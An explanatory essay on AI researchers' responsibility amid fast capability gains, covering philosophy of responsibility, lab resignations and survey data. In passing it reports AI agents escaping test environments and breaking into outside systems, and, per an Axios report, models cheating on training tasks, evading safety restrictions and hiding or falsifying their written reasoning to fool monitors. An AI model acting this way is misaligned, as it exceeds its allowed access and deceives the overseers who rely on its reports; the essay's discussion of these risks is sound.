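# AI researchers' personal responsibility and the sense of being carried along by rapid progress

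## What does it mean for an AI researcher to be responsible, or to be carried along?

AI researchers design, train and test the computer systems that now write software, answer questions and work through long tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies, known in the field as frontier laboratories, train the most capable of these systems. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of their staff think the work does good and are not troubled by its speed. Others say that it moves faster than they think wise, and that none of them can slow it alone.

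That complaint combines claims about responsibility and being carried along, and both are vaguer than they sound. A person can be responsible for an outcome in some senses but not others, and people who feel swept up in a project may mean different things by it.

### Who does the work

Training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, begins with pretraining, a long stage in which the model learns from a vast body of data. Pretraining researchers choose the data, the model's internal design and the training method. They affect what models can do about as directly as any one person can, because every later stage builds on their work. Often they make training more efficient, so that a model reaches the same ability with less compute (processing power) or greater ability with the same compute.

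Reinforcement learning researchers then set the model tasks, let it make many attempts, and adjust it so that whatever led to success becomes more likely. They too directly affect what the model can do. Infrastructure engineers keep thousands of chips working together. Their work isn't the source of any particular skill in a model, but if they save a week on a training run, the model arrives a week sooner.

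Safety researchers look for dangerous abilities and try to make models do what people intend. Their effect on capability ranges from none to considerable, because a model that follows instructions better is also a better product. Academics mostly work with far less compute and publish openly, so their influence depends on who uses their results, sometimes years later.

In *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, Dent (2018) argued that everyone in the profession has a personal obligation to reflect on the effects of their work. He suggested asking whether the data fits the real problem, how a good-faith user might go wrong, and how many people a mistaken prediction will hurt and how badly. These questions suit someone who designs a tool for judges or hiring managers. A pretraining researcher has no particular user in mind, which makes the obligation much harder to act on.

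### How fast the field is moving

Much of the present unease concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines the strict version as a system designing and developing its own successor with no human taking part. A better system would do better research and produce the next system sooner, so progress could speed up without anyone hiring more people. Progress could also stall if compute or data ran short, or if the systems proved poor at choosing what to try. Laboratories today have a weaker version, in which people run the research and use models as assistants.

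METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest outside look at this. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI models can do. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

METR is better known for the time horizon, a measure its researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to how long a task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. It measures task difficulty rather than the model's working time. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes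 a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

Models such as OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in that work, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, puts the doubling time at four months. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, while a four-month doubling time multiplies it by eight.

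The measure has known weaknesses. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Those tasks were mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people METR timed knew no more about each project than a new hire would. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute ones. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

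METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also states in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. That matters for recursive self-improvement because research depends on the kind of judgment needed to design useful evaluations.

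The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale. Anthropic keeps its own version, on which its models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reports. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. METR cautions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth in the comparison years may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take a fair amount on trust.

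The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he points to data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their real work. The tasks that models complete there are much shorter than the charts suggest, and at OpenAI their length grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasters' extrapolations implied. He has little data from Anthropic. Overall, progress on checkable tasks seems fast and has probably quickened, but how much of it carries over to messier work is still disputed.

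### Four kinds of responsibility

The word "responsibility" has several meanings. A lawyer has a responsibility to her client, meaning a duty. She may also be responsible for losing the case, meaning that others can properly hold her to account for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes these senses, and also separates accountability from merely having caused something. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart for a similar scheme, which also includes legal liability. Setting legal liability aside leaves four kinds of responsibility: causal, role, backward-looking and forward-looking.

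In a hypothetical case, a pretraining researcher named Mara finds a way to order the training data that gives the same results with 10% less compute. Her laboratory adopts it along with forty other improvements and uses the saved compute to train a stronger model. Nine months later, a criminal group uses the model to break into a hospital's network, and patients die while the systems are down.

One way to judge whether Mara caused those deaths is a test used by Porter and colleagues, on which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. This means that it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without it. The test works even when no single contribution made the difference. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, discuss a well-known example in which three people, unaware of each other, each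 pour a substance into a lake, and any two of the amounts would poison it. The lake would still be poisonous without any one person's amount, yet it seems wrong to say that nobody poisoned it. On this test each amount is a cause, because it makes a sufficient set when paired with one other. In the same way, if any thirty of the laboratory's improvements would have given the model the skill that the attackers needed, Mara's is a cause even though the model would have had that skill without it. If the laboratory had instead used her improvement to train the same model for less money, her work would have added nothing to the model's skill.

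Causing something is necessary for blame but far from sufficient. Mara's role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with her job. These include running sound experiments, reporting honestly, and perhaps letting the people who test for dangerous abilities know that the next model will be stronger than planned. The decision to release the model is part of someone else's role. Porter and colleagues add that an employer should not give people conflicting duties, such as making an engineer responsible for on-time delivery when this clashes with her duty to make the product safe. A laboratory can also fail to assign an important duty to anyone. Mara could then do everything in her job description and still fall short of the care that people owe each other.

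Backward-looking responsibility means being open to praise or blame for what has happened. According to Porter and colleagues, other people may ask Mara for her reasons if she was a cause, could in practice have chosen not to be, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame requires a further failing, such as a breach of a moral duty, and nothing in the story so far shows one. Suppose, though, that she had seen test results in which the new model broke into networks much like the hospital's, and had kept quiet because the launch was close. She could be blamed for that, even though her technical contribution is the same in both versions.

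Forward-looking responsibility is the obligation to see to it that something does or does not happen. Following the political philosopher Robert Goodin, van de Poel and Sand say that a person with this responsibility must find a process that will bring the result about, check that it is working, and step in when it is not. The director of a bus company has this responsibility for passengers' safety. She must hire qualified drivers and maintain the vehicles, but nobody expects her to prevent storms. By that standard, it would be unfair to make Mara responsible for preventing all misuse of the model, because she can't monitor misuse or intervene. The laboratory's chief executive is much closer to the director's position.

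Mara might still take responsibility. Van de Poel and Sand think it is reasonable for people to take responsibility for something they do not yet control if they can expect to gain some control by trying. Their example is a resident who worries about traffic in her neighbourhood and runs for the city council. Taking responsibility in this way is usually admirable but optional. It comes closer to a duty when the problem is grave or urgent, when few others could help, or when the person already has some connection with it. A pretraining researcher who believes her work is dangerous meets all these conditions, judged by her own beliefs. A colleague who thinks the danger is small has much less reason to feel obliged.

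### What "carried along" can mean

A researcher who says the work carries her along may be absorbed in it. The problems are interesting, results arrive every week, and on a good day she does not wonder where it all leads. Many people would call this the best part of the job. She may instead hold an inevitability belief, which is the belief that the technology will arrive whatever any person or group decides. Or she may feel trapped by competition. She would gladly slow down if rival laboratories did, but she expects her own to lose money and influence if it slows alone.

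These states of mind are distinct, though they often occur together and are easy to confuse. A mathematician can be absorbed in a training puzzle while assuming that governments could halt the field next year and never thinking about rival companies. An infrastructure engineer who finds his job dull and has no sense of a race may still be sure that advanced AI will inevitably arrive, even if only one company were working on it.

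A team leader may take no pleasure in the work and feel trapped by rivals, yet believe that a treaty between the United States and China would stop the race. Her sense of being trapped is hard to reconcile with the idea that the race is inevitable, because she is trapped by the lack of an agreement, and people can make agreements.

### Control and knowledge

*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the two conditions that philosophers usually set for praise or blame: the person had enough control over what she did and was sufficiently aware of what she was doing.

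To explain how much control responsibility requires, van de Poel and Sand build on a distinction made by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Regulative control is the power to act otherwise or bring about a different result. Guidance control over an action requires only that the action come from the person's own capacity to respond to reasons. Mara has this kind of control, because if she had been given a good reason to drop the project, she could have recognised it and acted on it. Guidance control over an outcome also requires that the outcome respond in some way to what the person does. Van de Poel and Sand suggest that at least one possible scenario in which her action makes the difference may be enough, though they concede that this condition may be too weak. If something like it is right, Mara may be responsible for the outcome even if she could not have stopped it.

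Competition affects how much control a researcher has, though perhaps less than it seems to her. She might fall behind a rival by acting differently, but that alone is not duress. The belief that advanced AI is inevitable bears on the knowledge condition for responsibility. Philosophers dispute whether blame requires a person to believe that she had an alternative. Neil Levy is among those who say it does, and Carolina Sartorio disagrees. Even on Levy's view, believing in inevitability is a weak excuse, because a researcher can think that advanced AI is coming regardless and still know that she could resign.

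Absorption raises a different question, whether a person must be conscious of a risk at the time to be responsible for it. Many philosophers think not, because such a requirement would let people escape blame by not thinking about what they do. Most also deny that ignorance is an excuse when it is the person's own fault. If Mara never opened the safety team's report because she was busy, her ignorance of what it said may be no excuse.

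Fast progress makes both conditions harder to meet, because checking on a process and stepping in take time. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A researcher who wanted to know what her contribution to one of them had done would have had little time to find out before the next was ready.

Even specialists find it hard to tell how far AI has advanced. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people outside the laboratories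 struggle to judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside.

Philosophers disagree about how precisely a person must foresee a harm to be blamed for it. Some think she must have expected the kind of harm that occurred. On that view, rapid change excuses a good deal, since hardly anyone can predict what a model two generations from now will do. Others think it is enough that she expected someone might be harmed. A researcher who has watched capabilities climb rapidly for several years has good reason to expect that the next model will do things this one cannot, and that some of them will be dangerous if misused. On this second view, she already has most of the knowledge that blame requires.

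## What do researchers inside the laboratories describe?

Like the hypothetical Mara, Jacob Coxon was a pretraining researcher. He worked first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, where he resigned on 8 September 2026 and explained why in a thread on X. Several people who still worked at the laboratories replied that he was right, and some researchers had already left with similar warnings. Others say they enjoy the same work.

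### Jacob Coxon

In the thread, which TheWrap quotes at length, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, that could improve itself. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to build the technology themselves. He ended by asking other researchers whether they should carry on working because "it's happening anyway", or use the moment to call for different conditions.

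Little in Coxon's earlier career suggested he would leave this way. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon, who is 27 and British, read the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school, so he knew the argument that AI could destroy humanity before he worked on it. He studied mathematics at Cambridge, tried commodity trading, and came to see AI as the most exciting opportunity on the planet. He joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month programme for researchers new to the field. Late that year he got early access to its first reasoning model, which worked through problems step by step, and marvelled at how it handled a tricky crossword. Will DePue, a former colleague, remembered him as a "normal researcher" with the typical concerns of people who know the technology well.

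A friend tried to talk Coxon out of working on pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, but Coxon stayed. He took the danger seriously but thought the time to act on it was still to come. He assumed governments would together slow development if that became necessary, and those years felt to him like "the warm-up to actual crunchtime". Meanwhile, the models got better at mathematics much faster than he had expected.

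Texas Public Radio (2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon moved in 2026 to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded because they thought the race was too fast. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he chose it for its reputation on safety. He stayed four months. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he told WIRED that colleagues spoke of the "endgame" and of "crunch time", and he described a consensus that the next year or two would be decisive for humanity. A week before resigning he switched from pretraining to safety research, but this did not relieve what he called a "feeling of impending doom". At first he meant only to leave, but he later concluded that his resignation could itself be useful.

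Coxon's complaint about Anthropic is narrower than his best-known phrase, "gambling with our lives", suggests. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) summarises his WIRED interview, in which he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and said he did not believe Anthropic was cutting corners on safety.

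That is hard to reconcile with the claim that neither company acts responsibly. Coxon answered, in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He was worried about what Anthropic would do later. He also said that people there sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. If he is right, some of the pressure researchers feel comes from an exaggerated view of their rivals.

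### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Like Coxon, he thought present models posed little risk, but he worried about recursive self-improvement leading to superintelligence. He said Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one, though he believed it was trying its best. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), which mocks the alarm, quotes a further post from 12 September in which he wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

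Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic but stressed that he was writing in a personal capacity, said that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down" and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He said the companies continue anyway because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing less responsible developers. He does safety research at Anthropic in the hope of making the worst outcomes less likely. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, also reports Marks's view that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour.

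Coxon emphasized fear of rivals, while Marks cited both that fear and money. This difference affects how trapped the companies are. If Anthropic hurries only because it fears a reckless competitor, an agreement that slows the competitor removes the reason to hurry. But if it also hurries for revenue, it has a motive to resist such an agreement or push against its limits.

Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* cautions that Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate for an unprecedented event, not a measurement, and that plenty of serious researchers put the risk far lower. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is technically compatible with 70%, but the two chose very different numbers even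 though both work with frontier models, so working with the models evidently does not settle how large the risk is.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has much more influence over the pace than any of these people. Two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki published an essay called "An Alien Mind". In passages quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he wrote that racing forward at all costs seems absurd to anyone who has grasped the stakes, and that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

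The words "for much longer" are compatible with continuing at maximum speed for now. Nolan reports that, nine days before the essay, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model. The company had also paused parts of its development that summer, after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. So Pachocki's essay may be sincere. He may think that the present training run is safe enough but that a later one would not be, or he may expect a rival to gain if OpenAI stops alone. In November he published a second essay, which called for industry-wide limits that laboratories would exceed only if they understood their models' behaviour well enough.

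### Other departures

Bilal Chughtai, who worked on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, explained his departure in a LinkedIn post on the Monday after Coxon's thread, according to Asianet Newsable. He had entered the field in early 2022 and thought progress had accelerated dramatically since then. Capabilities were improving much faster than alignment research, he wrote, and researchers had only a rudimentary understanding of how to train systems that "deeply want what we want". Yet he did not consider the outcome settled. He wanted companies to coordinate, end the "manic race" and slow, but not stop, the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up.

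Alex Turner, another former Google DeepMind researcher, supported Coxon's claim that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. His job had been to think about how to prevent that. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, and later wrote that AI companies were racing to build machines much smarter than any human and that "we may not survive this".

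Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that the world was in peril. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he did not specify why he was leaving, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to "truly let our values govern our actions". He may have meant momentum, the tendency of a project to keep its pace whatever its staff think, or something much more personal.

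### Enthusiasm, routine and doubt

Boris Cherny of Anthropic gave Platformer a very different account of life in a laboratory. He had an idea for a programming tool and spent every night and weekend on it, thinking about nothing else. The people sitting near him started using it first, then those further away, and within a few weeks much of Anthropic was using it every day. His interviewer asked whether he had sensed at the time that software engineering had just changed forever. Cherny replied that he had been "so focused on shipping" the product. It is a happy memory, and nothing in his account suggests hidden unease.

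Coxon's first years at OpenAI had some of the same quality, and he kept some of his enthusiasm after he left. Gonzales reports that Coxon still expects AI to speed up discoveries in biology and medicine, and sees those benefits as a reason to control the transition well. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* sketches a typical data scientist at Anthropic, who watches models improve all day, "often mesmerized, even spooked", and spends evenings and weekends with friends discussing whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humanity. The sketch describes a type and not a named person, but its mix of fascination and fear fits Coxon's history.

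Things that alarm outsiders can also become routine for researchers. Coxon told Axios that models' ability to recognise when they are being tested was once science fiction and is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

Some evidence supports the staff who are not worried. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. Gonzales reports that the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. When testers directly told one of the models, Mythos 5, that its actions were affecting the real internet, it mostly stopped. A researcher could reasonably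 conclude that these failures are rare and that engineers can prevent them. But even strong indirect signs that the internet was real made little difference to what Mythos 5 did, and Anthropic admitted that its first account of what the models believed had been too confident.

Nolan reports that executives at both companies say more powerful models also seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. If this is true, capabilities research achieves some of what safety research aims for, and pretraining researchers have less reason to feel torn. But Nolan adds that the consequences can be worse when a powerful model does not do what users want.

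Some of the best-known people who think the alarm is misplaced work outside the frontier laboratories. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the laboratories the chips on which most of these models run, so he has a financial interest in calm. He said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible, Hindustan Times reports. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports him saying that the laboratories would have to shut down if their models proved unsafe, that they would face enormous civil and criminal liability for damage, and that the fears are a distraction. He seems to mean that developers already have strong reasons to prevent harm, because the courts would punish them for it. This is a sensible point about harms such as a hacked hospital, but it does little to answer Hubinger, in whose worst case no one would be left to bring a lawsuit.

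The Next Web notes that other researchers put the risk of extinction at effectively zero because they do not think the field is heading for the jump in capability that Hubinger describes. Hubinger also regards the risk from present models as low, so they disagree with him mainly about whether recursive self-improvement will produce something drastically more capable. People who expect it to stall may feel no dread about the same models.

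### The Axios report of November 2026

Mills's Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the sources described unreleased systems that testers found difficult, and at times impossible, to control.

The sources said that during reinforcement learning, a more capable model also gets better at cheating on its tasks, sometimes by getting round safety restrictions. To catch bad behaviour, staff read the reasoning that models write out as they work, but the most advanced internal models had reportedly hidden this reasoning or written misleading versions to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher said that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

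Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some staff believed the problem could be fixed while others wanted to halt training, and that they also argued over whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic had delayed pretraining for a recent model to strengthen security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases.

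Some employees also thought that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks and would put profit first. This conflicts with Marks's remark that more senior staff are more concerned, and with Coxon's claim that he heard executives express fear in private. These accounts could all be right, because senior researchers and executives are different people, and an executive can sincerely fear extinction within ten years while underrating a failure that testers saw last week. The sources may also have known different executives.

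Andrew Curran, an AI commentator quoted by IBTimes UK, says the mood among people he knows at the laboratories changed in June. He attributes the change to models that had become more persistent and to what staff saw in internal tests. His account covers only his own acquaintances, but the timing would help explain why several researchers spoke out within a few weeks of each other in September.

### Absorption, inevitability and competition

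Cherny's story and Coxon's evening with the crossword are the clearest cases of absorption. Neither man complains about it. People absorbed in a problem seldom feel carried along by it, and may notice only later, if at all. Accounts that begin with distress therefore probably make absorption look rarer than it is.

Few of the named speakers appear to believe that the outcome is inevitable. Coxon used the phrase "it's happening anyway" to challenge an excuse he expected other researchers to make. Chughtai denied that the outcome was settled. Hubinger and Pachocki asked for a slower pace, which suggests they think the pace can be changed. According to TVN24's *Odszedł z giganta i alarmuje*, Coxon told CNN that people in the industry would like an international body to require a reasonable pace, but fear that others will go faster and less safely in the meantime.

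Most of the alarmed speakers describe the third state, in which competition traps them, but they tend to describe their company's position more than their own. Anthropic may lose ground if it slows alone, but that does not mean Marks must work there. He does not claim that it does, and he gives a reason for choosing to stay. Coxon said that people in the industry feel compelled to take part in the race, then showed by resigning that he could stop. The word "we" can obscure this distinction, because "we can't slow down" may be true of a researcher's employer without being true of the researcher.

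Coxon was absorbed for part of his time at OpenAI, but he was also counting on governments to step in before things became serious, so his years there don't quite fit any of these descriptions. Expecting others to intervene may be a common way to keep working despite doubts, because it doesn't require people to deny the danger or believe that the technology is inevitable.

### How much weight the accounts can bear

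Most of the named people who raised the alarm worked on safety, including Hubinger, Marks, Chughtai, Turner, Benton, Sharma and Williams. They know more about the dangers of AI than most of their colleagues, but many of them presumably chose the work because they were already worried. Coxon and Pachocki are better evidence about people who make models more capable. DePue remembers Coxon as a normal researcher, which suggests that Coxon's concerns were not unusual, but two people are too few to generalize from. Researchers who are content also have little reason to post about it, and reporters have little reason to call them.

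The witnesses are also less independent than their number suggests. Coxon and Benton were on the same British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and three of the team's six members later worked for AI laboratories. In London, Coxon went to parties at a house where the guests included two people who now hold senior posts at Anthropic. Hindustan Times reports that he made the decision to leave on his own, then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, who quickly amplified what he said. None of this makes him insincere, but people who read the same books and go to the same parties may be partly repeating each other's conclusions rather than confirming them independently.

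Confidentiality limits what researchers can disclose, whether they have left or stayed. Coxon rejected the label of whistleblower because he believed he had revealed no company secrets and had only said publicly what researchers discuss privately. Readers therefore got his conclusions without most of the internal evidence. The anonymous sources in November could say more about unreleased models, but outsiders can't check their accounts. Business Today describes them only as people familiar with internal discussions, so some may not be researchers.

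Researchers who leave and those who stay both have a choice to justify. Coxon had to explain, to himself as well as to others, why he gave up a well-paid job, and a grave danger is a good explanation. He also had his next career to consider. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* notes that he had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, and was thinking of becoming an independent commentator or working at an auditing agency. Those who stay need a reason to remain at companies they consider dangerous, and Marks has one in his hope that his research will reduce the danger. Their testimony is most credible where it doesn't help them justify their choice. Hubinger gained nothing obvious by admitting that his employer had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and Coxon weakened his own case when he praised Anthropic's conduct.

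Share ownership complicates this further. Coxon told Axios that employees must stay at Anthropic for six months before they own their shares outright, and that he left two months short. He could fairly say that he no longer gained from a higher Anthropic valuation, and Fortune (2026) credited him with acting on his views at a financial cost to himself. But he still has a stake in the industry because he holds shares in OpenAI, though he was harsher about OpenAI than about Anthropic. Hubinger and Marks presumably do hold Anthropic shares, and they posted while the company was preparing for a stock-market listing that, by Nolan's account, could value it at close to $2 trillion.

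Critics say that companies advertise their products' power by warning how dangerous they are. Coxon rejected this in his thread, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." He added that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and are more frightened in private. If the alarm were purely promotional, one would expect them to sound more frightened in public. Only insiders can check what people say in private, but Hubinger, Marks and Turner, from two companies, all confirmed that the belief in the danger is real.

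The charge is more plausible when aimed at the companies. An executive can be afraid of a technology and still find that the fear impresses investors. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic listed existential risk to humanity among the risk factors in its prospectus, but companies use such lists partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so we can infer little from the entry about what anyone there thinks. It is also unclear how such warnings affect investors. IBTimes UK relays a report that Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price for the first time in early trading on the day Mills's article appeared, though other news could explain the fall.

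Another version of the charge is that Coxon's exit was part of a plot to win regulation that suits the biggest companies. But the New York legislator Alex Bores has complained that technology companies say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. Those efforts are a good reason to distrust what OpenAI says about safety, and they also make it less likely that the company secretly wanted strict rules.

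Even sincere researchers can be wrong about the future. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was wrongly certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away. Coxon, who worked with much stronger models, was more careful. He told the Wall Street Journal in September 2026 that by the end of 2027 things "could be out of control already". Because he said "could", an uneventful 2027 would not strictly prove him wrong, but it should make people less confident in such forecasts.

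## How many AI researchers share these feelings?

Few staff spoke out in 2026, and several of those who did knew one another. Surveys reach thousands of researchers, but most respondents work at universities, and the questions are mainly about what AI will do to the world rather than how researchers feel about their own part in it. Interview studies come closer to covering laboratory staff, but they include a few dozen people at most.

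### The University College London survey

The largest of these surveys comes from University College London. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) gathered 43,325 AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024, picked 99,516 of the papers' authors at random and invited them by email. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 responses.

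The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, which is too high because it counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 people, or 5.3% of those invited, finished it, and the team analysed responses from 4.3%. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to answer. Researchers working nights to finish a training run probably ignored the email, though answers like theirs would matter most here.

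About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. That leaves roughly 980 people in industry and government. The published results do not separate frontier laboratories from other firms, so an engineer who builds fraud filters for a bank counts the same as someone who trains models at OpenAI. The survey is also old for the field. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that it predates reasoning models, which had impressed Coxon when he tried one early at OpenAI.

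According to Tech Brew, a majority of respondents (54%) thought AI had more benefits than risks, while 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater.

Many of them still had doubts about speed. Asked whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible, 40% said no and 29% said yes. Only 9% of all respondents thought the risks outweighed the benefits, so most of those who said no did not hold that view. But someone can reject maximum speed and still be content with the actual pace.

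### Inevitability and speed

The survey also asked whether "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable". AGI usually means a system that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, but the survey did not define it or specify a date. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 51% agreed or strongly agreed, 24% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 25% chose neither.

Respondents could agree that AGI is inevitable for different reasons, so the result doesn't show that half of all AI researchers believe it will arrive whatever anyone decides. One respondent might see no physical obstacle to AGI and expect people to keep working on it for a century. Another might think no company or government could stop it even if they tried. Only the second holds that belief. Agreement also doesn't mean that AGI is close. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a smaller survey of 475 members of the Association for the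 Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Respondents who called AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and also more likely to see more benefits than risks. But 5% of them gave existential risk or alignment as their chief worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable. The sceptics worried more about hype (10% compared with 2%). People who expect AGI seem to take both its benefits and its dangers more seriously, and on balance they favour faster development.

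This does not look like the resignation of people who would stop if they could. It fits the testimony from the laboratories, where hardly any of the alarmed speakers called the outcome inevitable. However, the survey asked each person only once, so it cannot distinguish between two possible explanations for the link. Recent progress might convince people both that AGI is certain and that it will do a great deal of good. Or people who already want fast progress might find it convenient to think that nobody can prevent it, in which case the belief would be partly an excuse.

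A majority of respondents also agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. They may feel that they have lost control of the field, but many of them were academics, so they may equally be complaining about companies with more money. One respondent's chief worry was that the leading edge of research "is not in universities".

### Who should answer for AI systems

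Two-thirds of respondents agreed that "the people who create AI systems" should have to answer for the effects their systems have on the world. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, because technology developers have often found it easy to shift responsibility onto users.

The statement is about backward-looking responsibility, and it doesn't specify who "the people who create AI systems" are. They could be a company's executives or every engineer who worked on a model. A university researcher may agree with the statement without thinking that it applies to her.

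Members of the public draw this distinction sharply when asked. After reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during testing, the polling company YouGov asked Britons who was most accountable. Of those polled, 56% chose the company that built and deployed the system, and only 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers. Nobody knows how the UCL respondents would have answered the same question.

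Responsibility for preventing harm is a separate matter. The team's earlier and fuller report, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), found that AI researchers and the public disagree about whose job it is to keep the use of AI safe. In one of the British surveys the UCL team used for comparison, the Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), the most common answer was an independent regulator, with 41%. Someone could consistently want a regulator to prevent harm and the developer to answer for it when prevention fails.

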